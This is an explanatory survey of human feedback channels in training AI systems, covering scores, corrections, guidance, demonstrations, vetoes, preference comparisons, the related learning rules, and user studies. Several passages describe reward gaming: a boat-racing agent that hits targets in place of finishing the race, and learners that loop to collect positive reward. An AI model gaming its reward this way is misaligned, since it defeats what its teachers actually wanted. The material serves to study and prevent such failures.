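# Separate Channels for Evaluation, Advice, Correction and Veto in Training AI Systems

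## What a teacher can tell a learning system

Many AI systems learn partly from people. A person watches the system act, or reads what it writes, and responds with a judgement, an instruction or an example, which a training algorithm uses to change the system. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine as they teach a child, by pointing things out and naming them, and in 1959 John McCarthy described a program, the "Advice Taker", that would learn from what people told it, as Najar and Chetouani recount in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2020).

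The *learner* is the system being trained. The *teacher* is the person who supervises it, or a program standing in for that person. A *channel* is a way of sending one kind of message to the learner, together with the rule for how the learner uses that message. Often the teacher has only one channel, some kind of score, and people tend to use it for other messages too. Using a channel meant for one kind of message to send another is called *overloading*. Separate channels may reduce overloading, but they also give the teacher more to learn and do, so experiments are needed to find out whether the benefit outweighs the extra work.

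### One trip across a carpet

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example, and at one point the robot wets the carpet with a mop. Suppose such a robot has finished the kitchen floor and is taking the mop back to its cupboard. The shorter route crosses the living room carpet, the mop is dripping, and the owner is watching.

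The owner can judge the trip by giving *evaluative feedback*, such as a thumbs-down, a two out of five or the remark that yesterday's trip was better. This indicates how good some behaviour was, and the learner has to work out the rest. A *critique* attaches judgements to identified parts of a behaviour, as when the owner goes through a recording and marks the four steps on the carpet as bad and the others as fine. A *correction* specifies how a particular past behaviour should have been different, for example that the robot should have turned left at the living room door and kept to the tiles.

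Suppose the robot is still at the door. The owner can point down the hallway, which is *guidance*, a message about what to do or attend to next. The owner can also take the controls and steer the robot round the carpet, which is a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour. *Advice in words* might be a rule such as "keep off carpets when carrying a wet mop". Pressing the stop button is a *veto*, which blocks or stops an action and need not include a score. The owner may press it because they disapprove of the route, or only because they noticed a cat in the way.

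These messages leave the robot with quite different things to work out. A thumbs-down for the whole trip could mean that the robot mopped badly, went too slowly or took the wrong route. The correction tells it which route to take, but not what to do with a wet umbrella next week. The rule covers the umbrella only if the robot can infer that the problem is dripping.

### How a learner uses a number

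Much of the research on human scores builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard terms. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the decision, such as where a robot stands and what it is holding. An *action* is something the system can do in that state. The *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state. After an action, the system receives a number called a *reward*, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps from now is worth about 5.9 now.

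In a video game the score can serve as the reward. A living room keeps no score, so somebody has to supply one.

Q-learning is a classic method for turning rewards into a policy. The learner keeps a table of estimates and revises one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate based on the latest step and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. The learner usually takes the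 action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries a random one because it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

Suppose the estimate for crossing the carpet is 2, the best estimate on the far side, close to the cupboard, is 4, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The owner's thumbs-down enters as r = −1. The bracket comes to −1 + 3.6 − 2 = 0.6, so the estimate for crossing rises to 2.3. If the value on the far side stays at 4, the estimate will settle at 2.6 however often the owner repeats the thumbs-down. The arithmetic is correct. But the formula treats the thumbs-down as a small penalty on the way to something good, whereas the owner meant that the robot should not have gone that way.

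If γ is zero, the bracket becomes −3 and the estimate drops to 0.5. Some researchers set γ to zero when the scores come from humans. Najar and Chetouani trace this practice to Dorigo and Colombetti in 1994, and report that Knox and Stone later compared several discount factors for human feedback and found zero to be the better choice.

### The button and the rule behind it

A designer who gives the teacher a channel decides which controls the teacher sees and what the learner does when the teacher uses them. These two decisions are easy to confuse. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) separates them by listing types of feedback apart from the parts of the learner that feedback can alter.

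Najar and Chetouani identify four ways a learner can use a teacher's message. It can add the message to the reward, as in the first carpet calculation. It can directly adjust the estimated value of the action, which is the effect of setting γ to zero. It can change the policy without using value estimates. Or it can let the message influence only its next action, leaving its estimates and policy unchanged, and then learn from the result.

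The same feedback button can be used with quite different learning rules. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes three well-known treatments of the same human score. TAMER, from 2009, builds a model that predicts the person's scores and picks the action with the highest prediction. Advise, from 2013, treats each score as a label that marks the action as right or wrong. COACH, from 2017, treats it as an *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse the action was than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. A trainer may praise a beginner's clumsy attempt but criticise the same attempt a week later, when the learner has improved. This change is expected if the scores are advantages, but it causes problems if they are supposed to be a fixed reward. If a study changes both the button and the learning rule, readers cannot tell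 which change made the difference.

Systems differ in what they learn when a person takes over the controls. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward: −1 for every step, then 0 at the end of a success or a large penalty at the end of a failure. From these rewards, a second model estimates which of the robot's actions were better than expected. An expert may also take over during an attempt, and the training treats everything the expert then does as good, regardless of the second model's estimate. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always provide good corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous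 Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that some other systems ignore what the person did with the controls and record only that someone stepped in.

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) built a robot with a separate rule for each kind of message from a teacher. The robot announces each action before taking it. If the teacher rejects the action, the robot does nothing and may propose another. If the teacher suggests a different action, the robot takes that one, and if the teacher stays silent, it goes ahead. Afterwards the teacher can answer "good", "bad" or "I don't know", which count as 1, −1 and 0. The teacher can also name subgoals before training starts, and the robot earns extra reward whenever it reaches one. Rejection is easy for the teacher, who can recognise a coming disaster without knowing the best action.

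### Two ways of sorting the messages

Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary. "Feedback" and "advice" mean different things in different papers, and "critique" sometimes means any score. Two surveys propose different ways to organize the terms.

Najar and Chetouani sort a teacher's messages by how they reach the learner. They set aside demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task, and call everything else advice. General advice, such as a written rule, can be understood without knowing when it was given, while contextual advice depends on the state in which the teacher gives it. Contextual advice is either guidance, which is about future actions, or feedback, which is about past ones. Feedback can be evaluative or corrective.

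Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, describe each message along nine dimensions. The most important here is intent. A person may want to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may not intend to teach, as when someone winces. Three more are whether the message is explicit or implicit, whether the person volunteers it or answers a query, and whether the person judges one behaviour or compares several. The other five are how abstract the message is, whether its target is something the person saw or imagined, how long a stretch of behaviour it covers, how many options the person had, and whether the learner has other sources to learn from.

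| Message | Najar and Chetouani | Metz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Feedback about past actions | Intent to evaluate; includes ratings and comparisons |
| Critique | Another name for evaluative feedback | A good-or-bad or numerical judgement, often of a whole episode |
| Correction | Feedback about past actions | Intent to instruct |
| Guidance | Advice about future actions | Intent to instruct, under the name "action advice" |
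| Demonstration | Separate from advice | Intent to instruct |
| A general rule in words | General advice | Intent to describe |
| Veto | No category of its own | No type of its own; stopping appears as an example of a binary choice |

The two schemes differ most in how they classify corrections. The timeline groups them with scores, because both look back at what the learner did, while intent groups them with demonstrations, because both show the learner what to do. The timeline makes it easy to see one common form of overloading, in which a teacher rewards the robot for what it is *about* to do and so uses a feedback channel to give guidance. Intent better explains why a correction conveys so much more than a low score. Neither scheme has a proper place for the veto, perhaps because both grew out of the question of what a message teaches, and a stop button serves its main purpose even if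 the learner learns nothing from it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts a mathematical approach that treats many of these messages the same way, as choices from a set of options.

The labels on real controls add to the confusion. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) gave people a screen for teaching a robot arm, with one button for "guidance" and another for "correction". The guidance button marks a movement the robot has already made as one to follow, and the correction button marks one to avoid, without showing what would have been better. Both are closer to evaluative feedback, as defined above, and change how heavily past movements count in the next update.

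### Language models

For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In outline, its teachers use two channels. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. These are demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to train a *reward model*, a separate program that assigns a number to any answer. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how choices relate to numbers:

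P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and P is the probability that a person prefers A. If the scores are equal, P is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 88 per cent if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit people's choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

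Picking one answer over another is a form of evaluative feedback that carries very little information. The person may have preferred the answer because it was correct, shorter or more polite, but the record contains only the choice. Metz and colleagues point out that users of commercial chat systems are often similarly limited to a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers.

Bahrpeyma lists two variants. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the picks without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI has an AI system produce feedback that follows written principles. The principles are advice in words, but when the feedback takes the form of picks, the learner receives the principles as evaluations.

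### What counts as better teaching

Comparisons between channels turn on three outcomes.

*Learning speed* is how much training the learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers usually plot average reward or success rate against the number of episodes or the number of messages from the teacher. The choice of axis can change which learner appears faster, since a learner that needs few episodes may need the teacher's attention in every one. Amin and colleagues report successful tasks per hour, which measures how fast the trained robot works, not how fast it learned.

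*Fidelity to intent* is how closely what the system learned matches what the teacher wanted, including in situations the teacher never commented on. A system can earn a high reward without it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a program that was supposed to race a boat but could earn more by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. In a simulation, the experimenter can write down the true goal, hide it from the learner and check the learner's behaviour against it in new situations. With real people, researchers have no such record of the true goal, so they rely on judges. In one laundry test, Amin and colleagues counted a shirt as a success only if the robot folded it correctly within 200 seconds with the collar facing up. This clearly tests one wish stated in advance, but not the unstated wishes, where a poor channel would be expected to cause problems.

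*Burden on the teacher* covers time, mental effort and the knowledge needed to give a message. Researchers count messages and minutes, ask people how taxing the work was, and measure response times, which Metz and colleagues suggest as a rough sign of mental load. Burden also affects the other two outcomes. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less feedback as a session goes on, and that less of it is positive. A tiring channel therefore gives the learner less data, and the data is more skewed.

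The channels also differ in the effort they require from people. Najar and Chetouani observe that a demonstration needs unbroken concentration, while an instruction for the next step is easy to put into words but takes time to deliver, which is a problem when the task moves fast. A general rule needs no attention during training, but the person writing it has to understand the task and know something about the robot's sensors, which the robot's owner may not.

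## Theory of what is lost when one signal carries several messages

A learner with a single score channel applies the same rule to everything the teacher sends through it, including messages that aren't scores. Very small tasks are enough to show what goes wrong, but not how often real teachers cause it.

### Credit for the wrong action

A robot is setting a table. It has just picked up a spoon, and the teacher wants it to pick up the bowl next. The only control is a button worth +1, so the teacher looks at the bowl and presses the button as encouragement. Q-learning credits the point to the action the robot has just taken. With all values at zero and a learning rate of 0.3, the update is:

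Q(spoon) ← 0 + 0.3 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.3

Picking up the bowl is still worth 0, like the robot's other available actions. With eight actions to choose from, the robot has a one-in-eight chance of doing what the teacher asked. The next time it faces the earlier choice, it will prefer the spoon, whether or not that was a good choice. If it was a mistake, a later −1 changes the spoon's value to 0.3 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.09, so the teacher's first actual evaluation of that choice does little more than cancel the effect of the misunderstanding.

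Designers already correct for one timing problem, people's reaction time. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a grid-world task in which each score is spread over whatever the learner did between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, uses a fixed delay of just over a second, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original COACH. Both methods assign the score to past behavior, which helps with late verdicts but not with requests about the next action.

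### Praise for going in circles

Scores can mislead a learner even when each one lands on the right action. Take a task in which the learner moves from A to B and then finishes. The teacher gives +1 for moving from A to B, −0.5 for going back, and +1 for finishing from B. Each score is a sensible comment on the action it follows. But a learner at B can finish, which is worth 1 and ends the task, or it can go back to A and collect the +1 for reaching B again. If it does this forever, the value L of looping from B satisfies

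L = −0.5 + γ × 1 + γ² L, so L = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

At a discount factor of 0.95, L is 0.45 / 0.0975, or about 4.6, so the learner never finishes. At 0.75, L is about 0.57, and the learner finishes. The learner's choice changes at about 0.82. A teacher could get the learner to finish at 0.95 by giving a reward of 5 for finishing. At a discount factor of 1, however, the loop's total reward grows without limit, so no finite reward for finishing is large enough.

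Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. They observe that people give more praise than punishment. Many tasks contain a circuit that a learner can repeat, so a generous teacher will probably leave at least one circuit with a positive total. At a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 reward per step has a discounted return of about 50 if repeated indefinitely. A teacher could in principle make sure that no circuit has a positive total, but Knox and Stone doubt that people can do this naturally, and most of the trainers they tested created positive circuits.

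Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add extra rewards. After discounting, the agent must lose as much by going back as it gained by going forward, so that it earns no extra reward for going in a circle. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that human scores can violate this condition because people give them irregularly and sometimes get them wrong.

A lower discount factor is the simplest defence, and researchers had been using it without noting the pattern. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects with human scores used values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas projects with programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. One project with human scores used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its value.

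Short-sighted learning also has a disadvantage. At a discount factor of zero, the teacher can use scores to convey which action to take in each state, but not to convey a goal, so the teacher has to manage every step. A learner that knows the goal can find another route when the usual one is blocked, and may find a better route than the teacher knows.

Knox and Stone's alternative is to remove the ending by sending the learner back to A when it finishes, so that the rewards it receives afterwards count towards the value of finishing. In the example, a learner that finishes every time now receives +1 on every step, for a total of 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 4.6 for looping. With this change, Knox and Stone achieved what they describe as the first successful far-sighted learning from human scores. But the positive bias caused problems again when the learner mostly updated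 its estimates for states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do.

### How much a message can carry

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. Answering a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely removes one *bit* of uncertainty. A yes/no score therefore carries at most one bit, while a choice among n actions carries up to log₂ n bits. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with eight actions, where a recommended action carries three bits.

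The gap is often wider than three to one. If one of eight actions is right and the learner tries them at random, the first score is usually "no", which rules out only one action. The first score carries about 0.54 bits on average, and the learner needs four or five tries to find the action the teacher could have named at once.

Overloading uses up some of this capacity. Suppose a teacher gives a true verdict on the last action half the time and presses the button for unrelated reasons the other half, matching the true verdict only by chance. If good and bad actions are equally common, the score is right about the last action 75 per cent of the time. The information it carries about that action falls from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits, so the learner needs roughly five times as many scores to learn the same amount.

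A count of bits leaves out the teacher's effort, which is usually greater for a recommendation than for a verdict. It also does not explain the results of Griffith and colleagues, although Bignold and colleagues cite them as a comparison between recommended actions and yes/no scores. In those experiments, the simulated teacher only labelled each learner's last action right or wrong, and the differences in results came from the learning rule.

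### Reading scores as labels

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm is Advise, which uses scores as labels for actions and never adds them to the reward, an approach they call *policy shaping*. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

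Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2. With C at 0.8, the probability that the labelled action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. With C at 0.55, it is only 60 per cent. The learner multiplies this probability by the one it has estimated from its own experience, then rescales. If its own trials favoured a single alternative by 70 to 30, a learner with C at 0.8 would still choose the labelled action about 87 per cent of the time.

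Labels do not accumulate along a route, so a learner cannot collect them by going in circles. The rule also handles the wet carpet better, because with C at 0.8, three thumbs-down reduce the labels' support for crossing it to 1.5 per cent, however attractive the far side is.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the gain over a learner with no teacher, as a share of the highest possible reward. With a correct label after every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while a learner that converted the labels into rewards gained 0.54 and 0.11. When only half the actions were labelled and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise gained more than the reward-based learner in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The reward-based learner could also fall into endless loops in Frogger,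 so the researchers had to keep its rewards small.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. That is true of Δ, which is a number. But the learner never discounts Δ or passes it from one state to another, and those are the operations that produce loops.

More seriously, C describes random errors, but overloading causes systematic ones. If the teacher presses "right" to ask for the bowl every time the robot picks up the spoon, after five presses the learner assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the spoon being correct. Advise assumes that every label refers to the action just taken, and Griffith and colleagues left misplaced credit to later work.

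### Reading scores as advantages

COACH, introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), interprets a score as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of continuing from state s as the learner usually does. An action worth 5 should score +1 when V(s) is 4, but −0.5 once practice has raised V(s) to 5.5. The learner makes an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one, and the size of the change depends on the size of the score.

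This interpretation also stops the learner from accumulating reward by repeating a loop of actions, provided that teachers do score this way. Advantages in a state average to zero over the learner's own choices, because V is the average of Q over those choices. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a variant of COACH converges under advantage feedback, meaning its policy eventually settles.

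The proof does not cover a teacher who sends something else. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares the main ways of interpreting a score. It reports that, in earlier tests with artificial feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the scores matched the learner's assumption. It adds that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. So no single rule for interpreting scores can be safe for every teacher.

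### Reading every message as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general rule that covers scores, demonstrations, words and stop buttons. They treat any message as a choice that the teacher made from a set of options. The designer has to specify the *choice set*, which contains everything the teacher could have sent, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because a reward function assigns numbers to behaviour and cannot assign one directly to a sentence or a button press. In the simplest case, the probability that a teacher with reward function r chooses option c is:

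P(c | r) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. β describes how reliably the teacher picks the best option. When β is zero the teacher chooses at random, and when β is large the teacher almost always chooses the best one. If the options are two attempts and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry rule that developers use for language models.

| Message | Choice set | What the message stands for |
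|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts on show | The chosen attempt |
| Demonstration | Every attempt the teacher could have made | The attempt the teacher made |
| Physical correction | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stop | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Instruction | Every instruction in the domain | Any path that obeys it, all equally likely |
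| +1 or −1 | Reward or punishment | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the teacher expected |

The learner infers the reward from the message. Suppose crossing the carpet is worth −2 if the mopping robot's owner cares about the carpet and 1 if not, while standing still is worth 0 in both cases. With β at 1, an owner who cares presses stop with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't care presses it with probability 0.27. If the robot starts with even odds, one press raises its probability that the owner cares from 50 to 77 per cent.

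That belief is wrong if the owner pressed stop because of a cat. The robot's possible explanations didn't include cats, so it attributed the press to the carpet. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the learner never sees an implicit choice set, and the inferred reward may be worse if the designer specifies that set incorrectly.

### Can the learner work out the type of message?

This framework suggests that separate channels may be unnecessary. If a learner can infer whether a button press was a verdict, a request or a warning, the teacher can keep using one button. Zhang and colleagues propose research on a probabilistic model that would infer the kind of feedback and adapt to the trainer.

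The timing of a signal can help a learner infer which message it carries. Suppose 30 per cent of a teacher's button presses are requests about the next action and the rest are verdicts. Suppose also that 80 per cent of requests and 10 per cent of verdicts come in the pause before the next action. The odds that a press in that pause is a request are then 0.3 × 0.8 to 0.7 × 0.1, a probability of about 77 per cent. Gaze or tone of voice might raise that figure.

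For this calculation, the designer needs the right list of message types and a rough estimate of how often this teacher sends each one, neither of which the button supplies. The types must also differ observably. If requests and verdicts arrive with the same timing and expression, more data will not separate them. Someone has to measure how often and in what way teachers send each type, probably by asking them what they meant, and these habits can change as the learner improves.

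Correctly guessing a message's type does not recover content that the teacher never sent. Even if the robot identifies a press as a request, the press does not specify that the teacher wants it to pick up the bowl. One bit cannot single out one of eight actions, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as where the teacher was looking. A sentence, however, can both name the bowl and show that the message is a request, and some learners sort sentences by type.

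Separate channels can also help a learner infer what the teacher wants, because the teacher's choice of channel is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice "meta-choice". They simulated a robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava, with a teacher who could either stop it or correct it. In one layout every available correction led through lava, so a sensible teacher would stop the robot. A learner that considered the rejected corrections became surer that lava was bad. In another layout the teacher corrected the robot although stopping was possible, and the learner could infer that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, considering the unused channel reduced the learner's later losses.

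The benefit depended on a realistic model of the teacher. When the simulated teacher picked channels at random but the learner assumed the choice was deliberate, the learner's beliefs became very inaccurate. When the teacher chose with at least moderate care, errors in the assumed level of care did much less damage. Jeon and colleagues advise against assuming deliberate choice for people who choose channels poorly. They also note that effort complicates the inference, since a person may avoid a correction only because the robot is heavy.

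### How far each channel narrows down the goal

Even if a learner knows the type of every message, it can infer more about the teacher's goal from some types than from others. In July 2026, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proved this for an idealised case. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to find the weights. The teacher never makes a mistake and can send as many messages of one type as needed. Under these conditions, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or stops.

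Suppose, for example, that a robot receives a penalty of b for each step and an additional penalty of a for each carpet square it crosses. The first route takes eight steps and avoids the carpet, the second takes five steps and crosses four squares, and the third takes nine steps and crosses two. If the owner demonstrates the first route, the robot learns that 8b is no more than 5b + 4a, so a is at least 0.75b. The demonstration sets no upper limit on a. If the owner also says that the second route is better than the third, the robot learns that 5b + 4a is no more than 9b + 2a, so a is at most 2b. The robot can then infer that it should cross the carpet in another house where crossing four squares saves ten steps, which it could not infer from the demonstration alone.

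The general proof uses the same idea. A demonstration ranks the best route above others from the same starting point, but it does not rank those others against each other. A correction ranks two routes from the same starting point, and a stop ranks standing still against the rest of one route. Comparisons can rank any two routes, so they can express all of these rankings. They have a strict advantage over another channel only if they can express a ranking that the other channel does not already imply. For corrections, this requires at least two starting points.

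Much of the result is therefore built into the definitions, because the proof allows the teacher to compare every possible pair, which for 1,000 routes means 499,500 pairs. The order changes when the teacher can send only a realistic number of messages. In a small grid world with five messages of each type, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most and stops least. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 messages to become about as precise as demonstrations, while corrections and stops remained far behind even at 20. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own grid worlds, where demonstrations were best to ask for early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

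No channel can reveal a preference that every option in the environment satisfies equally. The 2026 work proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward uncertain. In a flat without stairs, for example, no route has stairs, so the owner's messages cannot show how much stairs matter.

The choice of environments also had a large effect in the simulations. A teaching program with access to the true reward selected informative grid worlds and then informative messages within them. Whichever of the four channels the program used, the resulting learners made no mistakes that reduced their reward in ten unfamiliar grid worlds. When messages were selected at random, learners lost some reward with every channel. In a second task with lava, learners learned more from random stops than from random comparisons, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while the two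 routes in most random pairs touched the same amount of lava. A human teacher would rarely have such complete information about the goal and the environments.

The channels also leave out different information, as *MAVRL* (2026) found in another grid world. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, although they could overrate places the learner often passed through. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, and stops showed what to avoid but not where to go. A model trained on all four closely recovered the true reward.

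## Experiments on how people use a single reward signal

A score that carries more than one kind of message can mislead a learner, but this matters only if teachers use scores that way. To find out, researchers have given people a single control and observed how they used it. A +1 is logged the same way whether the person meant "well done" or "now pick up the bowl", so each experiment needs a way to identify what the teacher meant.

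### Sophie's Kitchen

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) built a video game in which a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake through Q-learning. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. The robot can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. To finish, it has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. After some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, Sophie loses a point and the task restarts.

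Eighteen people played. A player could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. Players were told they could send only feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do. They could, however, click on an object to show that their feedback was about it. Sophie's learning rule treated an object reward like any other reward, but the log recorded the chosen object for the researchers.

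An object reward meant as a verdict should concern the object Sophie has just used. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards did. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at positive rewards given to an empty bowl or tray while Sophie was facing the shelf. They thought these rewards had to be requests to use the object, because nothing about it deserved praise yet. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should attend to next, and some added that this "didn't seem to work".

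This is good evidence that people will use a score to give guidance even after being told that they can't, but weaker evidence of how often they do it. The figure of 15 counts players, some of whom did this much more than others. Other players said they hadn't understood what object rewards meant to Sophie, so some of the clicks may reflect confusion. Letting players attach rewards to objects also probably encouraged them to point at the object they wanted Sophie to use next. Ordinary rewards weren't attached to objects, so nobody can tell how many of them were requests. All but one of the players succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake the cake, so the experiment didn't measure how much using rewards as guidance hurt her learning. A follow-up measured this by giving some players a separate guidance channel.

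### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so Sophie's later improvement does not fully explain the high share of praise.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie, and several said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. In that case they were using the score to motivate as well as to evaluate, which is another form of overloading. Or players may have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing. A Q-learner doesn't visibly react to a negative reward, and any improvement shows only when it next faces the same choice. If so, a robot that visibly undid its mistakes might get more balanced scores through the same control.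 The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

The number of rewards players gave per action also rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. By the third quarter, many players were giving about one reward for every action. Players explained that they had come to realise their feedback was helping. This pattern is a disadvantage for a Q-learner, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

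By contrast, many players tried object rewards early on and then stopped, having correctly worked out that the rewards had no special effect. They may then have stopped trying to guide Sophie, or they may have kept guiding her with ordinary rewards, in which case the guidance can't be identified from the log.

### Training a dog to walk home

A teacher who sends only verdicts can also confuse a learner. Mark Ho and colleagues studied this with a virtual dog, first in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and then in a longer series of experiments, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers on the first paper also worked on the second, so the two are not independent.

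The experiments compared two hypotheses about what people think a reward does. The *reinforcement* hypothesis is that teachers expect the learner to collect as much reward as it can, so they use rewards as incentives. The *communication* hypothesis is that teachers expect the learner to work out what they want, so they use rewards to tell it whether an action was right.

For a single choice, such as pressing a lever, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the researchers needed a task with several steps. In their task, a dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path leads up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are a garden. The dog should take the path home and keep out of the garden.

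A teacher who sees rewards as incentives should reward the dog mostly for reaching the house. A teacher who sees them as comments should praise every correct step, but this creates a loop of the kind that Knox and Stone described, in which the dog can keep collecting reward. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. The three steps on the path are correct, and so is the last one, which takes the dog out of the garden. Each lap therefore brings four rewards and two punishments, which is a net gain if rewards and punishments are the same size.

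In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece. They rated each move on a slider from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (1). The scores around the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and Ho and colleagues report that 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. Only one person's scores followed the pattern that suits a learner that maximizes reward.

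To check whether these teachers thought a dog would hate scolding too much to go round the loop, the researchers asked them what dogs prefer. Of the 39 teachers, 35 thought a dog would rather be scolded twice and then praised four times than get nothing. So most of them had created an incentive they believed a dog would like.

Ho and colleagues found 15 people who roughly marked moves as right or wrong, and 16 who instead rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. With the second style, the dog can earn a net positive reward by pacing back and forth. Neither hypothesis had predicted this style. The instruction to get the dogs home "by staying along the path" may have contributed to it, although most of these 16 people mentioned the house when asked what they were teaching.

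A single move out of context may not be much like teaching. In the next experiment, 37 people taught one dog for eight game days. They believed the dog was responding to them, but it improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. On the last day it walked the loop. The average total was still positive, at +0.67, but it was lower than before, and only 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. When another 41 people watched the dog behave perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, the average total was not distinguishable from zero.

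This result fits the communication hypothesis less well than the earlier results do, because teachers reduced their rewards as the dog improved. But they still praised correct steps along the path, at about 0.43 on the slider, and the researchers tested only one loop, so other loops may still have given the dog a net gain in reward.

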